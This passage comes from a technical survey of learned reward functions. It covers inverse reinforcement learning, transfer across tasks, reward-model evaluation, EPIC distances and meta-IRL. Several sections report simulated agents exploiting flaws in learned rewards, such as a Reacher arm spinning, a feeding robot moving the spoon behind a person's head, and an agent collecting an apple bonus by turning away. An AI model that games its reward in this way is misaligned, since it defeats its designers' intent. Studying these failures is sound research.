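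The ranges for other tasks cover 20 pairs of training and test tasks, with averages of 0.33 for speed and 0.56 for action size. An agent with no shared reward reached 0.40 for speed and 0.52 for action size. That baseline comes from a single task, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a reward learned from one task contributed almost nothing in another. This is surprising for action size, because the true reward is the same function of the same four numbers in every task.

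With six training tasks, the new agent's average speed was 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the true shared reward and 0.32 for an agent trained on the task reward alone. The learned reward closed about 76% of the gap between the task-only agent and the expert. Average action size was 2.75 for the new agent, 2.95 for the expert and 1.57 for the task-only agent, so the learned reward closed about 86% of that gap. The new agents still completed the task at least 98.9% of the time. The correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

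### Why a new agent can fail on the same task

Glazer and colleagues suggest that a reward learned from one task relies on features peculiar to that task. If the expert always moves its hand over the wall at the desired speed, the discriminator can recognise the expert by the hand's position as well as by its speed. *f* may then reward positions above the wall, which is useless for closing a drawer. When six tasks share the network, the expert's positions differ from task to task but its speed doesn't, so speed is a more reliable clue. Similarly, the walker's choices in a muddy field couldn't distinguish mud from grass.

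This explanation fits the failures in other tasks better than the failure in the original task, where the wall was in the same position. That failure may have occurred partly because the reward and the policy train together. Older IRL methods trained a policy to completion after every change to the reward, and this repeatedly tested whether the reward could produce good behaviour. Adversarial IRL makes only a few policy updates each time, which takes much less computation. By the end of training, the policy closely resembles the expert, and *f* has mostly been learning to distinguish good behaviour from slightly worse behaviour. The final *f* may therefore give poor guidance to a new agent, whose first movements are clumsy.

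Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, found the same problem in other simulated control tasks. Rewards from modern IRL methods consistently failed to produce good new agents, even in the environment where the experts gave their demonstrations. They got better results by combining several reward networks, using a more stable training objective, and occasionally resetting the policy during training so that the reward was also trained on the behaviour of inexperienced agents.

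They also point out that a reward can favour the right behaviour but still be slow to learn from. For example, a reward that is zero everywhere except at the goal gives an agent no sign that it is getting closer. To speed up learning, they add a term to the reward of the form Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where Φ gives each state a score. Over an episode the intermediate scores cancel, and a correction at the last step removes what remains, so the term doesn't change which policy is best. They choose Φ by trying many random variations and keeping the changes that help new agents learn faster.

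Training on six tasks may help both by breaking the link between position and speed and by exposing *f* to a wider range of good and bad movements, across 30 combinations of task and target. Glazer and colleagues didn't separate these effects. Resetting the policy while training on a single task would be one way to separate them. If resetting fixed retraining on the original task but not transfer to others, that would suggest the two failures have different causes.

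### What the robot-arm experiments leave open

Between the second and third experiments, the number of tasks rose from one to six, but the number of task-target combinations also rose from five to 30. At 10,000 demonstrations for each combination, the total number of demonstrations rose from 50,000 to 300,000. A reward learned from 30 targets in one task would have shown how much of the improvement came from having different tasks. Glazer and colleagues also didn't report results for two, three or four tasks, so the experiments don't show how many tasks are enough.

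The final test used one unseen task. The researchers repeated each experiment five times from different random starting points, but this measures how much the result varies between training runs, not between tasks. They chose only tasks their learning algorithm was already good at. All the tasks used the same robot and the same kinds of action and observation.

The shared rewards were much simpler than the household examples that motivated the work. Speed and action size matter at every step of every task, so every demonstration provides evidence about them. A preference for closed cupboards matters only where there is a cupboard, so demonstrations of tasks without one provide no evidence about it.

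The results also depended heavily on the known task reward. Glazer and colleagues tested a baseline that applied adversarial IRL to several tasks without separating the task reward from the shared one. Although this baseline had demonstrations from the test task, its agents completed the task only 64% of the time in the action-size experiment and 68% in the speed experiment. Their average action size and speed were lower than those of agents trained on the task reward alone. In practice, an engineer's task reward may contain mistakes. The network *f* would then have to compensate for them, and since the mistakes would probably differ between tasks, the shared reward would become less accurate.

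### BC-IRL changes the training objective instead

It is also possible to learn a reward that can train new agents without adding tasks. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, kept the training task the same and changed how they scored the reward. They argue that adversarial IRL and related methods learn to give high rewards near the demonstrations and low rewards everywhere else. Such a reward can distinguish the expert from the current policy, but it gives little guidance to an agent that starts somewhere new.

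BC-IRL scores a reward by how well a policy imitates the expert after training on that reward. BC stands for behavioural cloning, which normally means training a policy to copy an expert's actions directly. In BC-IRL, each round begins with a small policy update using the current reward. The system then computes the average squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states. It works backwards through the policy update to find how a small change in the reward would have reduced this difference, and changes the reward accordingly. The policy is never trained directly to copy the expert's actions, so it can improve only through the reward.

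In a simple test, a point had to move to the centre of a square within five steps. The demonstrations were four paths, one from each corner. Adversarial IRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along these paths and uniformly low between them. BC-IRL learned a bowl-shaped reward that improved steadily towards the centre from every direction. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode. Guided cost learning is an older method related to adversarial IRL.

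| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning failed in the same way as Glazer and colleagues' single-task reward. The policy trained alongside the reward reached the goal, but a new agent didn't, even from the same starting positions. With adversarial IRL, a new agent did reach the goal from those positions but did worse from new ones. The average for new positions is very uncertain because there were only three runs (the standard error is 0.78). After three times as much training, the new agent also got close to the goal, with a squared distance of 0.08. The learned reward was highest in nearly the right place, so the main problem was how long agents took to find it.

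Szot and colleagues then tested a robot arm that had to reach a point in space. They learned rewards from 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and used those rewards to train new agents on goals from larger cubes. With 40-centimetre sides, the success rate was 100% for BC-IRL and 94% for adversarial IRL. In the largest cube, which has 55-centimetre sides and about 20 times the training cube's volume, the rates were 76% and 34%. Without further training, the original BC-IRL policy succeeded 48% of the time there, so the reward transferred better than the policy.

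More demonstrations from the small cube hardly helped. In the largest cube, BC-IRL succeeded 69% of the time with five demonstrations and 76% with 100, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adversarial IRL went from 42% to either 38% or 34%, as the paper reports both figures for 100 demonstrations.

These results are closest to Glazer and colleagues' experiment with new targets in one task. Szot and colleagues changed the starting positions and goals but didn't test whether a reward for reaching would help with another task, such as closing a drawer. BC-IRL also performed poorly in a harder version of the point task, with an obstacle in the way and episodes of 50 steps. The policy trained alongside the reward ended at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, but new agents ended at 0.62 from the same starting positions and 0.79 from new ones. A simple handwritten reward for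 reducing the distance to the goal worked better than the learned one.

### Rewards that use only what the tasks have in common

Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use several tasks but prevent the reward from depending on any state information that an encoder leaves out. The encoder compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers, called the abstracted state. For Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it reduces 17 numbers to 10. All the training tasks share the encoder, but each has its own decoder that reconstructs the original state. A discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's abstracted states from the learner's, and a small, separate network learns a reward from the discriminator.

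The runner had a disabled rear leg in one training task and a disabled front leg in the other, with 50 expert demonstrations for each. The test task was running with both legs working. A new agent trained only on the reward learned from both training tasks scored 5,835 under the true reward, compared with 6,420 for an expert and 4,513 for the best competing method. When Gui and Doshi learned a reward from just one of the training tasks, the scores in the test task were only 3,159 and 3,352. Single-task rewards did even worse when transferred between the two injuries. The reward learned with a disabled rear leg led to a score of 4,867 in its own task but 533 with a disabled front leg.

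An ablation, which removed one component at a time, supports the idea that the abstraction matters. Without the objective that trains the encoder and decoders to reconstruct states, scores fell only slightly in the training tasks, to about 4,100, but fell to 1,084 in the test task.

Gui and Doshi also tested the method on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. After training on two versions with different pairs of disabled legs, the method reached 87% and 88% of the expert's score on two new pairs. In another test, one leg was disabled in both training tasks and was the only working leg in the test task. The new agent scored 152, against 1,655 for an expert. Adapting the encoder with a single demonstration from the test task raised the score to 1,397. Two training tasks were enough when they covered the relevant movements, but not when the leg needed in the test was disabled in both.

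With ten training tasks, the method reached 87% to 94% of the expert's score on five new versions of Ant. Gui and Doshi conclude that more training tasks make the reward more transferable. This is plausible, but they tested the ten-task and two-task rewards on different tasks, so the scores don't show how much the extra eight training tasks helped.

The learned reward didn't always work on its own. In a simulation of robotic care, Gui and Doshi learned a reward from two tasks in which a robot feeds a person, one who sits still and one with tremors. They used it to train a robot to scratch an itch. That robot scored −20.1, compared with −1.2 for an expert. When they added a bonus for reaching the correct place, the score rose to −3.8. Like Glazer and colleagues, they had to supply the goal of the new task and could learn only what the tasks shared.

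The method's success also depends heavily on its settings, including how strongly training penalises a discriminator whose output changes too sharply between similar states. With a penalty strength of 1, new agents scored about 4,600 in both Half Cheetah training tasks but only 3,228 in the test task. With a strength of 10, which was used for the main result, they scored about 4,400 in the training tasks and 5,835 in the test task. Someone choosing between the two values using the training tasks alone would have picked 1. If Gui and Doshi used the test task to choose 10, their main result is too optimistic.

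## Reward models that do well on held-out comparisons and fail in use

The easiest way to check a reward learned from comparisons is to hold some comparisons out and count how often the reward is higher for the option the person picked. If the held-out comparisons come from the training tasks, they can't reveal an error that appears only in new tasks, such as the walker's. They can also miss an error in the training tasks themselves, because an agent trained on the reward may behave in ways that none of the comparisons include.

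### High accuracy and a spinning robot arm

Erickson, Dragan and their colleagues showed this in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each simulator came with a true reward, and the researchers trained an expert on it. To get a range of good and bad behaviour, they replaced anything from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 recordings, using the true reward to decide which was better. This gave 52,326 comparisons for training, and another 60 recordings gave 1,770 for testing.

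Finally, they trained new agents on the learned reward in the same task. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the learned reward | Success of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher total to the failing agents than to the successful ones (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). The failing agents had followed it well, so poor training doesn't explain these failures. With the largest dataset for Half Cheetah, the simulated runner, the learned reward instead gave the successful agents a higher total (816 against 191), but agents trained on it succeeded only 33% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the agents' training.

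The agents in Reacher folded the arm and spun it. The true reward depends only on distance to the target and effort, but in the training data faster joints happened to go with slightly higher reward, and the network learned a small bonus for speed. Suppose each unit of speed adds 0.01 to the learned reward, and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5. The bonus in that data never exceeds 0.05 per step, so it rarely changes which of two recordings scores higher. But an agent that spins at a speed of 200 gets a bonus of 2 per step, enough to outweigh a penalty of 1 for being far from the target.

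Removing speed and the other irrelevant features drastically improved performance in Reacher, and agents did worse the more of these features the researchers left in. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, where the network had learned the wrong relationship between a relevant feature and the reward. The true reward there depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Most recordings approached the mouth from the front, so a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved towards the back of the head fitted the recordings nearly as well as the true one. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. To rule that reward out, the learner needs recordings in which the spoon goes too far.

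More comparisons of the same kind had mixed effects. Going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised success in Feeding from 6% to 60%, but success in itch scratching never rose above about 1%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% while the agents' true score fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Accuracy was even less informative when the simulated person answered with Bradley-Terry noise, which made about 3% of the answers wrong. Test accuracy was then at least as high as with perfect answers, but the agents did far worse. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than rewards trained on less data with 98.5%.

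### How an agent finds the errors

Held-out comparisons test a learned reward on a sample of behaviour, but an agent searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward. Suppose a learned reward is correct for 99% of outcomes but adds a huge bonus to the other 1%, chosen at random. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one outcome with the bonus, and in half of those pairs it is the worse outcome, so the learned reward ranks about 99% of pairs correctly. But if an agent picks the best of 500 random outcomes according to this reward, 99.3% of the time it will pick one with the bonus, whose true value is on average no better than that of a random outcome.

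Erickson and Dragan's team tried to fix this by penalising agents for entering states unlike those in the training data, using a classifier to measure how unfamiliar each state was. The agents did even worse, which the researchers think happened because the penalty gave the agents one more learned quantity to exploit.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, found a gap between the reward model's test error and the agent's behaviour when they used feedback from real people. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching two red blocks. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and the researchers used the recordings to train a network to predict what the agent would see after each action. Contractors then spent about 10 hours in total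 judging short clips generated by this learned simulator, drawing a curve for each clip that rated every moment from −1 to 1. The researchers trained a second network to predict these ratings.

Rahtz and colleagues held back some ratings and found that the reward model's error on them correlated "relatively poorly" with the agent's performance. They give no figure for the correlation but suggest two reasons. The first is that the clips showed random actions, or actions chosen to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible, and these don't necessarily lead to the states that the finished agent visits. The researchers had already made sure that the test set included moments near apples, near hazards and near neither. Even a test set with every type of situation can therefore miss the particular views in which the model is wrong.

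The second reason is that the agent was sensitive to small errors in the ratings. The curves rated how close the agent was to an apple, so it could have earned the most by standing next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. If the model predicts 0.68 instead of 0.72 beside an apple, the squared error is only 0.0016, but the agent gets no bonus for eating it. Sometimes the agent collected the bonus without eating anything, by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away.

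In the version with the cliff edge, the agent still ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random actions. But Rahtz and colleagues had to choose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual arena, which they point out wouldn't be possible in a real-world task. They thought a carefully made test set would be the most principled alternative, but making one took too long when they tried.

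### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, the method that Rahtz and colleagues used. Most earlier methods collected feedback on behaviour that an agent had shown in the training environment. ReQueST instead uses a model of the environment to generate hypothetical behaviour on which feedback would be useful.

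It begins with recordings of random actions, from which it learns how likely any sequence of states and actions is. Four reward networks then learn from a small set of rated demonstrations. To produce a query, the computer starts with a sequence τ and repeatedly adjusts its states and actions to maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here *p*(τ) is the likelihood of the sequence under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic the query has to be. *J* measures how useful an answer would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it in turn. One finds behaviour on which the four reward networks disagree most. Another finds behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so that the person can point out any that doesn't deserve it. A third finds behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour, and the last finds behaviour unlike anything the person has rated.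 The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the networks train on all the labels so far, and the process repeats.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a square with a goal region near the lower left and a trap near the upper right. The agent started in the lower left corner in training but in the upper right corner in the test, where it had to get around the trap to reach the goal. They compared ReQueST with two baselines whose queries covered only behaviour in the training environment, generated in one by an agent following the current learned reward and in the other by an agent acting at random.

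Neither baseline succeeded in the test environment. Their agents started in the lower left and rarely got near the trap, so their reward models didn't learn to recognise any of the unsafe states. As a result, the test agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. ReQueST's first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, because the demonstrations had moved up and right towards the goal and the networks had extrapolated beyond it. The simulated user labelled these positions neutral, which corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

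In the original environment, with the original starting position, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. A designer who tested only there would have had no reason to choose ReQueST, and might have chosen a baseline that failed completely when started from the other corner.

Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the experiment favourable to ReQueST. They put the new starting position next to the trap and used a program that answered every query correctly. They also set λ to zero and made each query a single jump from the start to any point in the square, so the method could generate queries about the trap without finding a way to reach it. In another test, the reward model learned to classify handwritten digits from 5 to 9 and then had to classify digits from 0 to 4, but the model that generated the queries had been trained on all ten digits.

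Much of the benefit came from being able to ask about any state. When the researchers picked random points in the square instead of optimising the queries, the reward model still learned, but more slowly. In a car-racing game, however, optimised queries worked clearly better than random ones. The starting states in that game were the same in training and testing, but the baselines rarely drove off the road and so learned little about what to avoid. ReQueST performed best there with the most realistic queries, and leaving out the low-reward queries reduced its performance most.

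### When a finished reward cannot train a new agent

An agent that trains alongside its reward can hide gaps in it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the first agent the sampler, because its behaviour supplies the clips for comparison. After each round of comparisons, the reward changes and the sampler trains further. Once this process ended, the researchers ran the retraining test, using the same learning algorithm for the new agent.

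They tested this in Half Cheetah, with 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step clips spread over 50 rounds. They varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. With more training, the sampler did better, but new agents trained on the learned rewards did worse.

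The mix of clips may explain this. With one million steps, the sampler improved slowly, so the comparisons covered behaviour from poor to good. With eight million steps, it soon ran well, and most comparisons were between two good clips. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward then overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. The sampler didn't need that guidance because it had learned the basics under earlier versions of the reward. This resembles the explanation for failed retraining in adversarial IRL, where the reward comes from demonstrations rather than comparisons. The role of the clips remains a hypothesis because the researchers varied the sampler's training and did not directly vary the mix. In a small grid world, training the sampler for longer had no such effect on new agents.

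Another grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, and the agent earned reward by staying in the inner room. Samplers usually stayed there, so few comparisons covered the outer room. A single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards in the outer room by chance, which could attract a new agent. Some new agents did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

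When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers performed about the same as before. The networks rarely made the same mistake in the same place. If their errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging can't remove an error that all five share, such as a bonus for speed that comes from the data. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helped in these small experiments may not help in larger ones.

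### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing a learned reward by training an agent on it is slow, and the agent's behaviour can be misleading even when the training goes well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. From best to worst, the person ranks them A, B, C, but the learner ranks them A, C, B. An agent goes to A under either ranking. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent that follows the learned ranking goes to C, which the person ranks last.

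Their alternative is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares a learned reward with the true one directly. Two rewards always lead to the same best behaviour if they differ only by a positive multiple or by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for some score Φ. EPIC therefore has to ignore both differences. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

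Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of *s*, the second term inside the brackets rises by the same amount and cancels it. The other terms cancel the shaping at *s*′ and any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

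Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point has to go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in one maze, then trained new agents on them in that maze and in another with the wall moved. The distances in the table use transitions from random behaviour, an expert, and a mixture of the two.

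| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | New agent's true return, same maze | New agent's true return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
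| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small EPIC distance from the true reward went with a good return in both mazes. The policies trained alongside the two adversarial IRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the first maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The EPIC distances indicated that these two rewards would fail with new agents, but the policies' behaviour did not.

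The researchers designed the Mirage reward to get a misleadingly good score on the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random behaviour rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so on either set of transitions Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. The mixture includes the spot often enough to reveal the difference.

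Erickson and Dragan's team found the same weakness in rewards that were not designed to be misleading. On the states used for learning in Feeding, a reward learned from noisy answers was closer to the true reward (EPIC distance 0.136) than one learned from perfect answers (0.165). On the states visited by agents trained on these rewards, the order reversed (0.164 for noisy answers and 0.130 for perfect ones). EPIC did detect one kind of error on the original states. The distance was 0.68 when the reward network had no information about where the food was, compared with 0.17 when it had all the relevant features. Agents trained on the reward that lacked this information moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

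Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where ‖*R*‖<sub>2</sub> measures the size of the true reward. *K* says how well the chosen transitions cover the behaviour of agents that are optimal under either reward. If such an agent ever makes a transition that the chosen set leaves out, *K* is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Including every conceivable transition equally often keeps *K* finite, but it can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ‖*R*‖<sub>2</sub> *D* can reach 64 million. The distances in the table are useful as evidence, but not because of this guarantee.

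Even with full coverage, a learned reward at a small EPIC distance from the true reward can produce the worst possible behaviour. Suppose there are two states, and both actions, left and right, lead to either state with equal probability. Both rewards give 100 for arriving in the first state and −100 for arriving in the second. The true reward also gives 1 for left and −1 for right, but the learned reward swaps these two values. The agent can't influence where it arrives, so only the action values affect its choice. An agent that optimises the learned reward therefore always goes right, which is the worst policy under the true reward. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01.

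*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance constructed like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee that the agent loses only a small share of the true reward at stake. This is consistent with the regret bound, which grows with the size of the reward and so allows the loss in this example.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments, so elsewhere researchers estimate it from samples. To check a learned reward this way, they also need the true reward, which they rarely have outside test beds. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other instead, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But if all the methods learned from data collected in the same muddy fields, they could all learn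 the same wrong penalty for grass.

### What each check catches

The table compares four ways of checking a learned reward. A designer can carry out the first two without training an agent.

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons from the same tasks | Overfitting to individual answers, and features missing from the model | Errors in states that are rare in those tasks |
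| Comparisons from new tasks | Features that went together in training but not in the new tasks | Errors in behaviour that the comparisons don't include |
| Regret of an agent optimised in new tasks | Errors that change behaviour there, including errors that only an agent's search finds | Errors that don't change the best behaviour in those tasks |
| Retraining from scratch in the original task | Rewards that worked only for the agent that trained alongside them | Wrong rewards that still lead to the right behaviour in that task |

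The walker's reward, which penalises grass instead of mud, passes the first and last checks because it always leads to the clean route in the muddy field. It fails the other two once they include dry grass. The robot-arm rewards that Glazer and colleagues learned from one task with five targets could also train new agents in that task but not in others. The Reacher reward passes the first check and fails retraining. It might well also pass a comparison test with new targets if the recordings still came from an expert with some random actions, because few recordings would show an arm spinning fast.

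Optimising an agent in new tasks finds the most kinds of error, but it takes the most work and its result is the hardest to interpret. Someone has to judge the agent's true performance in each new task, and a few tasks give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the agent does badly, either the reward or the agent's training could be at fault. Erickson and Dragan's comparison of totals can often identify which, and it needs only one example of good behaviour in the task, not the true reward. If the learned reward gives the failed agent a higher total than the good example, the reward is wrong. If it gives the good example the higher total, training has failed to find behaviour that the reward ranks above the agent's own.

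The same example can improve the comparison test if a person compares the new agent's behaviour with it, because this adds the states that the agent sought out to the test set. In Reacher, the average total learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for the arm that reached the target. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these totals imply a probability below 10^-18 that a person would prefer the arm that reached the target. A single answer preferring that arm would have exposed the error, but none of the 1,770 test comparisons included an agent that had trained on the learned reward.

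## Using earlier tasks to learn a new reward from few examples

One choice in one muddy field did not show whether the walker minded mud or grass, but a learner may already have data from many other people. If a hundred earlier walkers all ignored grass and differed only in how much they minded mud, a new walker who avoids muddy grass probably minds the mud. Here each walker is a separate task with its own reward, and the learner uses the earlier tasks to narrow down the possibilities for the new reward. Researchers call this meta-learning, or meta-IRL when the data are demonstrations.

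### A starting point that adapts quickly

*Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called MandRIL. It uses the earlier tasks to find initial weights for a reward network that can be turned into a good reward for a new task with a few small adjustments.

MandRIL builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a demonstrator following a path τ grows exponentially with the path's total reward *R*(τ):

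$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

*Z* is the sum of the same exponential over every possible path. With only two paths, the probability of a path is given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss *L* is the negative log probability of the demonstrations under the model. To reduce *L*, the learner raises the reward of states the demonstrator visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of states she visits less often.

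Training starts from random weights θ and alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the learner picks an earlier task *T* and adjusts the weights to fit a few of its demonstrations:

$$\phi_T = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_T^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. In the outer step, the learner calculates the loss of the adjusted weights φ<sub>*T*</sub> on other demonstrations of the same task. It then changes θ in the direction that would have made this second loss smaller. Over all the earlier tasks, it is solving

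$$\min_\theta \sum_T L_T^{\text{test}}\big(\theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_T^{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

The starting weights θ can therefore give a poor reward for every earlier task, as long as a small adjustment is enough to produce a good one. For a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes gradient steps on the few demonstrations it has. Xu and colleagues trained with only a few inner steps, but results on new tasks kept improving for up to 20 steps.

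The outer step takes a lot of computation because the learner has to calculate how changing θ would change the result of the inner step. That includes the effect on the expected visits, which Xu and colleagues compute by dynamic programming. The method therefore needs known dynamics and an environment small enough for this computation.

What a learner infers from the walker's choice depends on the penalties it starts with. She takes the clean 10-minute route instead of a 6-minute route across two patches of muddy grass. Suppose a learner is told that each minute lowers the reward by 1, starts with both penalties at zero, and takes two gradient steps with α = 0.5. It ends with penalties of 1.5 for mud and 1.5 for grass, because the two always occur together and get the same adjustment. If it starts instead with penalties learned from earlier walkers, 3 for mud and 0 for grass, it already predicts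 her choice, and two steps move the penalties only to 3.2 and 0.2. In a field where the short route crosses two patches of bare mud, the learner that started from zero takes the short route and gets 2 less reward than the long route would give. The learner that started from the earlier walkers' penalties correctly takes the long route.

The starting point θ acts much like a Bayesian prior, a belief about the reward before any data from the new task arrive. If the loss is quadratic in the weights, a few gradient steps from θ give the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

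### New objects and new houses

Xu and colleagues tested MandRIL on two sets of tasks in which the reward network had to work from images. In SpriteWorld, each image is an overhead map with three objects from the video game StarCraft, one of which is the goal and two of which are obstacles. The simulated expert receives a penalty of 1 for crossing a dirt tile, 2 for grass and 8 for an obstacle. The researchers trained on 1,000 tasks built from 100 objects and tested on 32 new tasks. In each new task, the learner saw demonstrations on one map, and its reward was tested on another map with the same objects in different places, so a learner that had only memorised the demonstrated path would fail.

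With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL had much lower regret than learning from scratch, which needed 20 or more demonstrations to catch up. MandRIL also beat the other methods when the new tasks used objects absent from training.

The second set of tasks took place in simulated houses, which the agent saw in first person. In navigation tasks it had to reach an object or place, and in pick-up tasks it also had to carry an object somewhere, such as a cup to the bedroom. The reward network received images in which the simulator had labelled the type of each object. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks, then tested on 236 new tasks in the same houses and 173 in new houses, with five demonstrations of each. The table gives the success rate of the best policy under each learned reward.

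| Method | Pick up, same houses | Navigate, same houses | Pick up, new houses | Navigate, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary pre-training, then adjustment | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before adjustment | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL raised success on pick-up tasks by 8 to 10 percentage points over learning from scratch, but success on navigation tasks by only 1 to 3. Learning from scratch was a strong baseline because it used the five demonstrations and every first-person image in the house, about 2,258 on average. The paper's overall success rates for MandRIL, 77.3% in the same houses and 82.6% in new ones, are too high to be consistent with the other figures in the table. Weighting pick-up and navigation tasks as in the other rows gives about 72% and 80%.

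Ordinary pre-training fits one reward to all the earlier tasks, then adjusts it to the new task. In every column, it did worse than starting from random weights. In SpriteWorld, pre-training on a single task was about as good as a random start, while pre-training on all the tasks was worse. One likely reason is that the same object is the goal in some tasks and an obstacle in others, so its average reward is misleading in both.

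Xu and colleagues didn't vary the number of tasks used to train MandRIL itself, so their results don't show whether it needed 1,000 earlier tasks or whether 100 would have been enough.

### Inferring the task from one demonstration

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which adapts to a new task by changing an extra input to the reward network, *m*, rather than the network's weights. *m* is a short list of numbers that describes the task, and a second network infers it from one demonstration. If the tasks differ in where the target is, for example, *m* can encode the target's position.

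PEMIRL trains these networks with a version of adversarial IRL. In each round, the inference network estimates *m* from a demonstration, and the policy and the discriminator both take that *m* as an extra input. The reward network could still ignore *m* and learn one average reward for all the tasks, so Yu and colleagues also train the inference network to recover *m* from the policy's behaviour, and train the reward to make that possible, which requires different values of *m* to lead to different behaviour.

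Unlike MandRIL, PEMIRL doesn't require known dynamics or labels showing which demonstrations belong to the same task. It does need to run its policy in the environment during training.

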